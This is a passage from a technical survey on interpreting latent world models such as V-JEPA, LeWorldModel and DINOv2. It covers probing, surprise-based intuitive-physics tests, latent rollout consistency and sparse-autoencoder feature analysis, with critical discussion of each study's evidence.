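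Being able to read a quantity with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a planner whose latent vector was the exact state of the simulated cart and pole, then added noise to its predictions of the next state. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the planner performed worse. In the simulation by Tan and colleagues, a linear probe read drag almost perfectly from a model trained with extra targets, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther. In a third study, Modgil found a direction that predicted a property of the flow almost perfectly, but moving the vector along it barely changed the output.

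Mehta and Baviskar tested whether a slide predictor uses the mass information that a linear probe can read. They deleted the directions from which the probe could read mass, then refitted the predictor. For raw pixels in the clean scene, a probe had read mass with an $R^2$ of 0.983, but the deletion lowered the predictor's $R^2$ by only 0.001. In the varied scene, the same deletion lowered it by 0.350. The clean-scene pixels show the box's position in every frame, so the predictor could get the information elsewhere. How much a prediction depends on a readable quantity can therefore change with the scene, even for the same representation.

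## Prediction error and latent rollouts as evidence of physical structure

A probe uses only the encoder's vectors, but much of what a JEPA has learned about how scenes change is in the predictor. Researchers can test the predictor directly by checking whether its error rises when something physically impossible happens, or by having it predict many steps ahead in a simulator and comparing the predictions with what happens there.

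### The violation-of-expectation test

Developmental psychologists show infants two nearly identical scenes, one of them impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to be there. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, ran this test on V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, with prediction error in place of looking time. The model encodes $C$ frames and predicts the vectors of the next $M$:

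$$S_t=\big\|p\big(f(V_{t:t+C})\big)-g(V_{t:t+C+M})\big\|_1$$

Here $V$ is the video, $f$ the context encoder, $p$ the predictor and $g$ the target encoder. The distance $S_t$ uses only the vectors that $g$ outputs for the future frames. The window slides through the video, and the average of $S_t$ is called the video's "surprise". The model gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher average, so guessing scores 50 percent.

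The test needs closely matched pairs of possible and impossible videos because the effect is small. For clips about object permanence, the rule that objects don't vanish, the average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Surprise varied by more than that among the possible videos, with a standard deviation of 0.016. A busy but ordinary scene can therefore produce more surprise than a simple scene in which a ball vanishes.

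V-JEPA got 98 percent of pairs right on IntPhys and 66 percent on GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and 62 percent on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks. So did two language models that accept video, but their task was different because they had to name the impossible clip in words.

Garrido and colleagues also compared five training runs of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks, property by property. These are some of the properties on which training helped:

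| Property | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Support (unsupported objects fall) | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on GRASP for colour constancy, solidity (objects don't pass through each other) or collisions. It also failed on gravity and solidity in InfLevel-lab, but those tasks depend on an introductory clip that lies beyond the model's memory.

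The scores are upper limits, because the team chose the number of context frames that worked best for each property. But they did this for every model, and a fixed context of two frames lowered V-JEPA's results only slightly. The effect also persisted after large changes to training. A V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still got more than 70 percent of IntPhys pairs right on every property, though training only on short clips of hand movements and object manipulation left the model near chance.

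Garrido and colleagues credit prediction in a learned latent space, but later results make that explanation less certain. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) report that Cosmos-4B, a video generator that works in the latent space of a pixel autoencoder, scored 85.4 percent on the original IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2's 87.2 percent. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the moving-average target encoder with a frozen one trained to reconstruct pixels, and report that their models also pass surprise tests. Their student network still predicts vectors, but the targets are not learned alongside it.

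### A harder benchmark

IntPhys 2 has photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four videos, two possible and two impossible. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it. In the possible videos, the ball changes course if there is a brick and rolls straight on if there isn't. In the impossible videos, it rolls straight through the brick or suddenly changes course when there is no brick.

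This design, which the original IntPhys also uses, controls for a bias toward one kind of motion. A model whose error was always higher for the ball that changes course would get one pair right and the other wrong, for a score of 50 percent. V-JEPA's 98 percent on IntPhys can't come from such a bias, but its result on IntPhys 2 could.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
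|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The gap between people and models is wider than the table shows, because the human raters judged each video on its own, and models scored near chance when they did the same.

Bordes and colleagues suggest memory as one likely cause, because the models process only short clips and the objects stay hidden for longer. Camera movement can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did poorly with a fixed camera. The information may also be present in the vectors without affecting the prediction error. In the probing study described earlier, an attentive probe on V-JEPA 2's vectors did far better than chance on a small set of IntPhys 2 scenes.

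### Teleportation and colour in LeWorldModel

Maes and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test on LeWorldModel in the simulated two-room navigation, Push-T and cube tasks. They compared an ordinary recording with one in which an object suddenly changed colour and one in which objects jumped to random positions. The jumps raised the prediction error significantly in all three tasks (p < 0.01), while the colour change had a weaker, non-significant effect. PLDM and DINO-WM reacted to both changes in the two-room task and Push-T, but neither reacted consistently in the cube task.

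Maes and colleagues conclude that LeWorldModel is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. The result shows that its vectors track position closely enough for a jump to stand out. That is a weak test, though, because a predictor that repeated the last vector would also have a large error when an object jumps. The two changes also weren't equally large, since in Push-T the agent and the block both teleported but only the block changed colour.

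Researchers also disagree about whether a weak response to colour is desirable. Maes and colleagues count it in the model's favour, whereas Garrido and colleagues treat an object changing colour as a violation the model should detect. An encoder that discarded colour entirely would do well by the first standard but fail by the second.

### Physics or motion?

Two papers from 2026 question what these errors measure. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether the error depends on physical lawfulness or just on the type of motion. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. For each scene, they rendered one continuation in which the sphere stops at the height of the platform and another in which it keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only over the platform, and falling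 further only over the opening.

The team rendered 256 versions of each of these four cases in three colour treatments, for 3,072 clips in total. A large V-JEPA 2 model received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the vectors of the rest. In each setting, both continuations start with the same frames, so the model makes a single prediction, which the test compares with both outcomes.

The mean error was higher for stopping than for falling in both settings. It should be higher over the opening, where stopping is impossible, but not on the platform, where stopping is lawful. On average, the prediction was closer to a falling sphere whether or not anything was in the way.

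Anyone who wanted to use surprise as an alarm would have to judge single videos with a fixed threshold. Hristov and colleagues set one on 24 separate configurations and tested it on the clips with unchanged colours. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of impossible clips it caught and the share of lawful clips it let through, was 53.9 percent. It raised a false alarm on about 69 percent of lawful clips, including every sphere that came to rest on the platform. Together with the accuracy for each setting (27.1 percent on the platform and 80.7 percent over the opening), these figures imply roughly the following:

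| Share of clips flagged as impossible | Sphere stops | Sphere falls |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% (lawful) | 54% (impossible) |
| Opening | 99% (impossible) | 38% (lawful) |

The threshold mostly detected stopping, although it flagged impossible falls more often than possible ones. That difference could reflect some sensitivity to the platform or just the different appearance of the two scenes.

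In a separate experiment, the same team took 192 videos of colliding and interacting objects and replaced short windows with a single repeated frame. A smaller V-JEPA 2 model had a higher mean error on these motionless clips than on the original clips. Shifting the hue of a whole clip lowered the error. The encoder processed the full window before the model predicted part of it, so information about the target could leak into the prediction. The results therefore concern this way of scoring a video rather than forecasting in general.

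Hristov and colleagues also tested LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which take actions as input. Replacing the true action with its opposite raised the error in all three models, so all three use the action. They also responded to colour. When a hue change and a wrong action altered the image by a similar amount, the hue change raised DINO-WM's error by 0.050, while the wrong action raised it by 0.003. In 233 of 256 Push-T episodes, LeWorldModel's error was higher when the block turned the same blue as the agent than when it turned an unfamiliar orange. Whether a model passes a colour test can therefore depend on which colour the experimenter picks.

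The paper proposes six checks before anyone interprets prediction error as physical surprise:

- whether probes can tell possible from impossible events
- how appearance and physical changes are arranged in the latent space
- whether wrong actions raise the error
- whether changes of appearance, or a frozen picture, alter it
- whether impossible events raise it under every condition
- whether a fixed threshold works on new scenes

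No model was tested on all six checks. V-JEPA 2 narrowly passed the first, with a linear probe that was 57.9 percent accurate on IntPhys 2, compared with 49.2 percent for VideoMAE2. For the platform test, the paper lists the fifth check as "contradicted" and the sixth as having insufficient evidence.

In V-JEPA 2's first layer, a hue change moved the vectors by about 57 percent of the typical distance between unrelated videos, and in the last layer by only 8 percent. But such measurements of how well the latent space is arranged barely helped to predict the error differences in the platform test, raising $R^2$ from 0.771 to 0.774.

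The platform test shows that prediction error can succeed on one benchmark without reliably signaling impossible events elsewhere. The test covers one family of simple scenes with limited cameras and lighting, and Hristov and colleagues don't conclude that V-JEPA 2 lacks physical knowledge. The result also doesn't overturn the 98 percent score on IntPhys, where the pairing rules out the same explanation.

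### Where the error occurs

The usual score averages the error over the whole picture, so an impossible video can come out higher because of patches that have nothing to do with the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation becomes visible by comparing the outlines of the relevant object in the two videos. They then calculated the difference in error for those patches and frames alone. For 150 pairs from a benchmark called Physical Concepts, the global and local scores compare as follows:

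| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global score correct | 47 | 19 |
| Global score wrong | 24 | 60 |

The two scores give different results for 28.7 percent of the pairs. Of the 66 pairs that count as successes under the usual test, 19 have no support at the site of the violation. In one of those 19, the impossible video's error was 0.0007 higher than the possible video's overall but 0.032 lower where the violation happened.

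These counts come from an early checkpoint of a small V-JEPA that Xu and Cai trained on footage from cameras worn by young children. The model was right on 44 percent of pairs by the global score and 47 percent by the local one, both below chance. The table therefore shows that a correct global score can be accidental, but not that this is common in stronger models. On continuity, the rule that objects follow an unbroken path, the original large V-JEPA was right on about 68 percent of pairs by the global score and 73 percent by the local one. A small model trained on a different collection of children's footage fell from about 80 percent by the global score to 54 percent by the local one, so its apparent success came mostly from other parts of the video.

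Agreement between the scores doesn't by itself indicate understanding. Agreement was about 89 percent before training, fell to 59 percent, and returned to 89 percent by the end of training, when accuracy on this benchmark was still near 50 percent.

The local score also has a weakness, because V-JEPA's target encoder mixes information from the whole clip into every vector, so a vanished ball can change the vectors of patches far from where it was. The error at the site can also be misleadingly high for a possible video. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had a higher error there for the possible video than for the impossible one, perhaps because only the possible video had an object moving through the spot.

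### Comparing a latent rollout with the simulator

With a simulator, researchers can test the predictor on ordinary motion. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let $f$ be the true dynamics, which turn a state $s$ and an action $a$ into the next state, let $r$ map a state to the encoder's vector for it, and let $\hat f$ be the learned predictor. The first condition is

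$$\hat f\big(r(s),a\big)=r\big(f(s,a)\big)$$

The first condition is that predicting from an encoded state gives the same vector as encoding the state that follows. Suppose a ball on a track has position $p=0.2$ and colour $c=0.4$, and the encoder outputs $(p+c,\;p-c)=(0.6,\;-0.2)$. If a push moves the ball to 0.3, the new vector is $(0.7,\;-0.1)$, so a faithful predictor has to add 0.1 to both numbers. The second condition is that different states get different vectors.

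Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how nearly a model meets the first condition over $H$ steps. The model starts from the beginning of an episode, receives the recorded actions, and feeds each prediction back in to make the next one. The published definition is an $R^2$ averaged over coordinates and weighted by their variance, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum_e\|z_{e,H}-\hat z_{e,H}\|^2}{\sum_e\|z_{e,H}-\bar z_H\|^2}$$

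where $z_{e,H}$ is the vector for what really happened in episode $e$, $\hat z_{e,H}$ the prediction and $\bar z_H$ the average over episodes. A perfect model scores 100 percent, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Both sums are of squared distances, so rotating the latent space doesn't change LRC, and a high value doesn't show that individual coordinates are interpretable. It also doesn't guarantee that the vectors contain the important parts of the scene. A JEPA that encoded only the fixed background behind a moving dot could score 100 percent, which is why Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also use probes.

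Probes alone are not enough either. In the noisy-planner experiment described earlier, where the task was to swing up a pole on a cart, the probe's score stayed perfect despite noise in the predicted transitions, because a probe does not use the predictor. The noise lowered both LRC and the reward.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then scrambled the state with an invertible nonlinear function. Linear probes scored poorly even without noise, while nonlinear probes still scored 1. The reward again followed LRC. In a third version, the transitions were exact and the noise affected the encoder. LRC collapsed in this version while the reward could stay high, so LRC doesn't always predict task success.

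### Three world models on three simple tasks

The learned models in the study were DreamerV3, which reconstructs images and learns from rewards; TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards without reconstruction; and LeWorldModel, the only JEPA of the three. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each on Pendulum, CartPole (the cart and pole) and Reacher, once from images and once from the simulator's true state, and tested them on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. The table gives the CartPole results, with velocity error again shown as a percentage of the control probe's error.

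| | LRC at 10 steps, true state | LRC at 10 steps, images | Velocity error, true state | Velocity error, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. This holds for the models trained on images, whose rollouts diverged from the true trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. The version of LeWorldModel given the true state is an exception on CartPole, where it still had an LRC of 99.9 percent after 30 steps and earned a reward of 757. Across the tasks, probes recovered velocities much less accurately from models trained on images than from those given the true state, but recovered positions about equally well from both.

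Accurate rollouts and high rewards often did not occur together. A version of TD-MPC2 that received one image and the true velocities earned a reward of 865, although its LRC after 30 steps was only 5 percent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its policy and value networks, which learn from rewards, make up for the inaccurate predictions. LeWorldModel has no such networks and depends on planning with its predictor. From images, it earned only 151 despite its high LRC at 10 steps. Those steps cover just 0.2 seconds, far less than it takes to swing up the pole. Even this reward relied on a network trained to decode the true state, which the planner used to score plans. Scoring them by the distance between latent vectors gave lower rewards.

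Missing velocities partly explain the models' difficulty with images. Supplying the true velocities raised LRC at 10 steps from 29.6 to 80.8 percent for TD-MPC2 and from 96.7 to 99.6 percent for LeWorldModel, but LeWorldModel's reward rose only to 178.

To test whether the form of the input also matters, the researchers trained LeWorldModel on CartPole states scrambled by up to three layers of an invertible function. The input still contained the full state, including velocities. With one layer, the position error was about 0.5 percent of the control's and the planner solved the task. With two layers, the error was above 1.5 percent and the planner failed, although either figure would normally count as excellent decoding in a probe study.

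These tasks are simple and deterministic. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the failures as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, not as evidence that all latent world models are inaccurate.

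## Sparse features and discrete codes extracted after training

A probe can only find a quantity that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search a trained encoder's vectors for recurring features without labels, and researchers then try to name those features. Most of this work is on language models and image encoders such as DINOv2, and very little is on JEPAs.

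### Three objects in two coordinates

An encoder can store more features than it has coordinates, as long as only a few features occur at a time. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a latent space has two coordinates, and the encoder represents a picture by adding up one vector for each object in it: (1, 0) for a ball, (−0.5, 0.87) for a box and (−0.5, −0.87) for a cup. The first coordinate rises for a ball and falls for a box or a cup, so it doesn't correspond to any single object. But a picture of a single object produces a vector along one of three directions, and the direction identifies the object.

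Two numbers can't determine three unknowns by themselves. A ball with a box gives (0.5, 0.87), but so do two balls, two boxes and a cup, because the arrows for one ball, one box and one cup add up to zero. If pictures rarely contain many objects, the explanation with the fewest objects is probably the right one, so a method that looks for sparse explanations can recover the contents.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much exploiting sparsity helps. With a million possible features, 100 of them active at once, a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity needs about 920 coordinates, while a linear readout needs about 20,000, far more than the 4,096 of a typical language model. A linear probe can therefore miss a feature even if the encoder adds it to the vector linearly.

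### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network trained on the vectors of a frozen encoder. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, it turns each vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f(x)$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

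ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the latent space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the amount of one dictionary direction in the reconstruction. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes total activation, which pushes most entries to zero. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. An SAE with the three arrows as its dictionary could describe a picture of a ball as (1, 0, 0). After training, a researcher looks at the images that activate each feature most strongly and tries to name what they have in common.

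Rotating the latent space doesn't affect what an SAE can find, because the dictionary can rotate with it and leave the features and the loss unchanged. SAEs are therefore attractive for JEPAs, whose training usually leaves the axes undetermined.

### The monosemanticity score

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed measuring this by how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. If $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$, the score is a weighted average over all pairs:

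$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}$$

If a feature has an activation of 1 on two photographs of kingfishers, and their similarity is 0.9, its score is 0.9. If it also has an activation of 0.5 on a photograph of a bus, whose similarity to each kingfisher photograph is 0.1, the score drops to 0.5. The similarities come from the vectors of an image encoder, so the score depends on which encoder the researcher chooses.

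### Features in DINOv2

The strongest favourable result for a self-supervised image encoder comes from Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They trained SAEs on all 40 layers of DINOv2 and checked the features against WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that contains the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each feature, they listed the classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. The feature's ontological coverage is the share of that category's classes that activate it. A feature that responds to every class of whale and nothing else scores 1. If it also responded to trombones, its score would be close to zero, because the smallest category containing both is very large.

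| | Number of features | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |

Having eight times as many SAE features as original coordinates doesn't explain the gap. If the coordinates had passed the 0.99 threshold at the same rate as the SAE features, about 60 would have passed. The comparison with random vectors uses equal numbers and is just as lopsided.

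Still, those 479 features are less than 0.1 percent of all the SAE features, and a feature that responds to a single class scores 1 automatically. The 90 features in layer 36 that covered a whole category of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships, are more informative. The measure probably also gives sparse features higher scores, since an ordinary coordinate is almost never zero and so responds to many unrelated classes.

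Stevens and colleagues compared SAE features from DINOv2 with those from CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions. One CLIP feature responded to the skyline of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps, so it would be wrong to label it "Brazil". They found a similar difference for a "crash" feature, which in CLIP responded to wrecked cars, plane crashes and cartoons of accidents.

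Stevens and colleagues attribute these differences to CLIP's training on text. They searched for particular features by hand, so DINOv2 may still represent such concepts in a form they missed. The lamps show that a person can easily misname a feature after seeing only a few images.

### I-JEPA through the features of a language model

Naming visual features is difficult, whereas many SAE features of language models already have labels. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, used those labels for three image encoders: I-JEPA, DINOv2 and CLIP. Their method, VISTA, passes the patch vectors of a frozen image encoder through a linear map, the projector, into a frozen language model. Only the projector learns. Its loss is

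$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\big\|\mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\big\|_2^2$$

The first term rewards the language model for correct text about the image. The second rewards patch vectors $e^l$ that existing SAEs, trained only on text, can reconstruct at each of the chosen layers $M$. A patch of fur may then activate a feature already labeled "cat".

Kravets and colleagues tested whether such labels appear in the right place. They took the three strongest features for each image, kept those whose labels matched an object in the picture, and checked whether the patch that activated each feature most lay inside the object's bounding box. With the language model Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), the patch was inside the box in 92.7 percent of cases for DINOv2, 70.2 percent for I-JEPA and 20.1 percent for CLIP.

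Kravets and colleagues suggest that I-JEPA's training spreads information between neighbouring patches, because each patch vector must be predictable from its surroundings. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with I-JEPA's design, in which the target encoder processes the whole image before any patches are selected for the loss.

The experiment is weaker evidence about I-JEPA's own latent space than the labels suggest. The projector learned from more than a million image-text examples, so it resembles a linear probe with a very large vocabulary. A correct "cat" label is evidence that a linear map can carry information about the cat into the language model, where later layers also process it, but it doesn't show that a search without labels would find a cat feature in I-JEPA. The 70.2 percent figure also covers only features whose labels matched an object, so it is not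 the share of I-JEPA's features that people can interpret.

### Video features that flicker

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026), the first systematic study of SAEs on video, used the image encoder DINOv2 and the video encoder VideoMAE. It did not include a JEPA either. Its main SAEs had 6,144 features, of which 64 could be active for any patch, and were trained on 10,000 clips of people handling objects. Some features were easy to name, such as one that responded to flat surfaces and another that responded to a hand pushing something off a table.

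These features were unstable over time. The SAE processes each patch of each frame separately and keeps only the 64 strongest features, so a slight change in the picture can cause it to replace one feature with another. A feature for a pushing hand might be active in frame 3, disappear in frame 4 and return in frame 6. The average correlation between successive frames was 0.435 for DINOv2's original coordinates and 0.277 for the SAE features, which is 36 percent lower.

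Dokme and Vishwanath added a loss term that rewards similar features at the same position in successive frames. This raised the correlation to 0.299, and a version that also sorts features into two groups reached 0.462. However, the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed fell from 0.454 to 0.281, so a dictionary better suited to following an object through a video leaves out more of what the encoder represents.

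Dokme and Vishwanath also found a flaw in the usual way of comparing monosemanticity scores. Each score uses similarities from the encoder under study, so an encoder that gives all clips similar vectors will make any feature look monosemantic. Scored this way, VideoMAE's features got about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36, which would normally suggest that VideoMAE is far easier to interpret. When Dokme and Vishwanath took the similarities from CLIP instead, both encoders scored about 0.68, and all twelve SAEs they compared this way scored between 0.67 and 0.68. Almost any set of features may well get that score on these clips.

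The result looks more favourable in a further test, where Dokme and Vishwanath trained a linear classifier to recognize actions from the SAE features, then removed the ten features with the largest weights. For the SAE with the added loss term, accuracy fell from 20.2 to 10.9 percent, while removing ten random features did not lower it. So the classifier relied heavily on a few features. But the classifier is a probe, so the result doesn't show that the video encoder itself relies on those features.

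### Eight codes for V-JEPA 2

Liu applied a more drastic simplification to V-JEPA 2, replacing each of its vectors with one of eight discrete codes. The frozen encoder turns a clip of 16 frames into 1,568 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. A small linear layer shrinks each vector to 256 numbers, and the method scales the result to length 1 and assigns it to the nearest of eight code vectors $c_k$:

$$s=\arg\min_k\|\hat z-c_k\|_2$$

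During training, each code vector moves towards the average of the vectors assigned to it. The method uses no labels.

Liu then compared the most common code in each video across five kinds of action. The actions were paired to represent physical differences: archery and bowling for grip, kite flying and high jump for the shape of the object, and marching and archery for rhythm. Five of the eight codes were still in use after training, but only three were the most common code in any video.

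| Share of videos | Code 5 | Code 4 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bowling | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| High jump | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kite flying | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Marching | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Chi-squared tests, which check whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance, gave p-values of 0.00012 for both grip and object shape and below 10⁻¹⁰ for rhythm. But each action had only about ten videos, so 10 percent is a single video. Liu acknowledges that the tests treated parts of the same video as independent observations. Counting each of ten videos 16 times gives the p-value of 0.00012.

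If each video counts once, the difference between marching and archery (three videos in ten against none) has a p-value of 0.21 under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. A difference of one video in ten against none has a p-value of 1. The experiment therefore provides no reliable evidence that the codes differ between actions.

Even if the differences were real, individual codes would not correspond to specific concepts. Code 5 was the most common code for all five actions, so it can't mean "archery" or "steady rhythm". Liu takes this as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents the physics that all these actions share, but also notes that eight codes may be too few to separate the actions. The paired actions also differ in other ways, such as archery taking place outdoors and bowling indoors, so a difference between their codes could reflect the background as easily as the grip.

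### Do the features match human concepts?

A high monosemanticity score or a few convincing images are not enough to show that a feature corresponds to the concept in its label. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested this correspondence directly on SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2. They used images of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and bird photographs in which people had marked 312 attributes, such as breast pattern. For each attribute, they looked for up to three features whose combined activity best matched the labels.

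A good match can still be misleading. If most spotted-breasted birds in the data belong to one species, a feature for that species will match "spotted breast" quite well. The team therefore used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as from a plain breast to a spotted one, and kept 2,933 pairs of bird images. In the other collection, the team removed one kind of object from each scene. The second score rises when features matched to the new attribute switch on and those matched to the old attribute switch off.

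Klotz and colleagues checked whether each score differed between trained SAEs and SAEs with random weights. For SAEs on CLIP, the monosemanticity score hardly changed when the weights or the activations were random. Their own two scores fell clearly, and the score for edited images dropped to nearly zero. A good monosemanticity score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

The two new scores did not always agree. In TopK SAEs for the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, up to 2,048 features, but their features responded less reliably to the edits. The SAEs also scored well below linear probes trained on the same labels. CLIP's vectors therefore contained attribute information that the SAEs did not isolate in a few features.

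*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) questioned the assumption behind SAEs. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few are active at once. The team trained 27 SAEs on patch vectors from DINOv2 and two other encoders. For each selected feature, a language model read captions of image patches that activated the feature, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict the feature's activations on other images. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations.

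The SAEs explained 89 to 99 percent of the variance in the vectors, but their average autointerpretability scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. These scores also did not correlate strongly with the monosemanticity score or any of the other usual measures. How well an SAE reconstructs the vectors is therefore a poor predictor of whether people will be able to describe its features.

The experiment is less decisive as a test of the hypothesis itself. One of the three types of SAE was barely sparse, with about half of its features active at any time. The sparsest type, with less than 1 percent active, reached the highest scores, from 0.28 to 0.43. Poor captions could also lower the score of a good feature. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model with human participants and found a correlation of 0.62, but the comparison covered only 14 images and two features, and the confidence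 interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

### New combinations of familiar features

A dictionary of separate concepts should also describe combinations that never occurred in training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with synthetic data and language models and found a problem that the ball, box and cup can illustrate. Suppose the training pictures always show either a ball with a box or a box with a cup. An SAE with separate directions for the three objects needs two active features per picture, for a total activation of 2. It could instead learn one direction for "ball with box" and another for "box with cup". Reconstruction would be just as perfect with a total activation of only 1, so the merged features give a lower loss.

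The vector for a picture of a ball with a cup is (0.5, −0.87). Both merged directions point away from it, and no sparse combination of them describes the picture better than leaving both features off. Someone monitoring these features would see neither the ball nor the cup. The same vector has an obvious sparse explanation in terms of the three original arrows.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used simulations to locate the fault in a similar way. An SAE's encoder estimates the active features in a single pass, which is fast but may generalize poorly. They replaced it with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse explanation of each vector separately. The gap remained when they kept the SAE's dictionary, because many of its directions were substantially wrong. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly, even in new combinations.

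The obstacle is therefore learning the dictionary. An older method that alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates learned better directions in small problems, but it also failed when the number of features was large. None of these experiments used a vision encoder, so we don't yet know how often SAEs merge concepts in DINOv2 or a JEPA.

### The model's structure or the tool's

Liu argues that any structure in the codes must come from V-JEPA 2, because the encoder is frozen and the method uses no labels. Freezing the encoder does prevent it from adapting to the method. But a method that sorts vectors into eight groups will produce groups even if the vectors vary smoothly without forming clusters, as Liu also notes. With two other settings, the method put nearly all vectors into very few codes, so the number of codes in use depended partly on the settings.

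As a control, Dokme and Vishwanath trained an SAE whose dictionary directions stayed random, so that only its encoder could learn. Its reconstructions explained 57.8 percent of the variance in whole clips, compared with 91.0 percent for the SAE with a learned dictionary. But a classifier recognized actions about equally well from both SAEs, with an accuracy of 19.6 percent for the random dictionary and 19.7 percent for the learned one. The better reconstruction shows that the learned directions reflect something about the vectors being reconstructed, but classification accuracy is no evidence that those directions are meaningful.

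Structure that belongs to the model should also reappear in a retrained SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data from the same language model. An SAE trained on 5 million vectors reconstructed nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2 percent of its features had a close one-to-one counterpart in the larger run. With 50 million vectors, 29 percent did.

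Ghosh and colleagues also proved conditions under which the features from two such runs must converge as the data grow. One condition is that every optimum of the SAE's loss gives the same features, apart from their order. This is an identifiability requirement like those for the encoders themselves, and nothing in the SAE's loss guarantees it. They cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different features. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who reported that the unstable features lie in small subspaces that recur between runs. If this also holds for vision encoders, an SAE can reliably find the region of the latent space that carries certain information, but how it divides that region into features is partly arbitrary.

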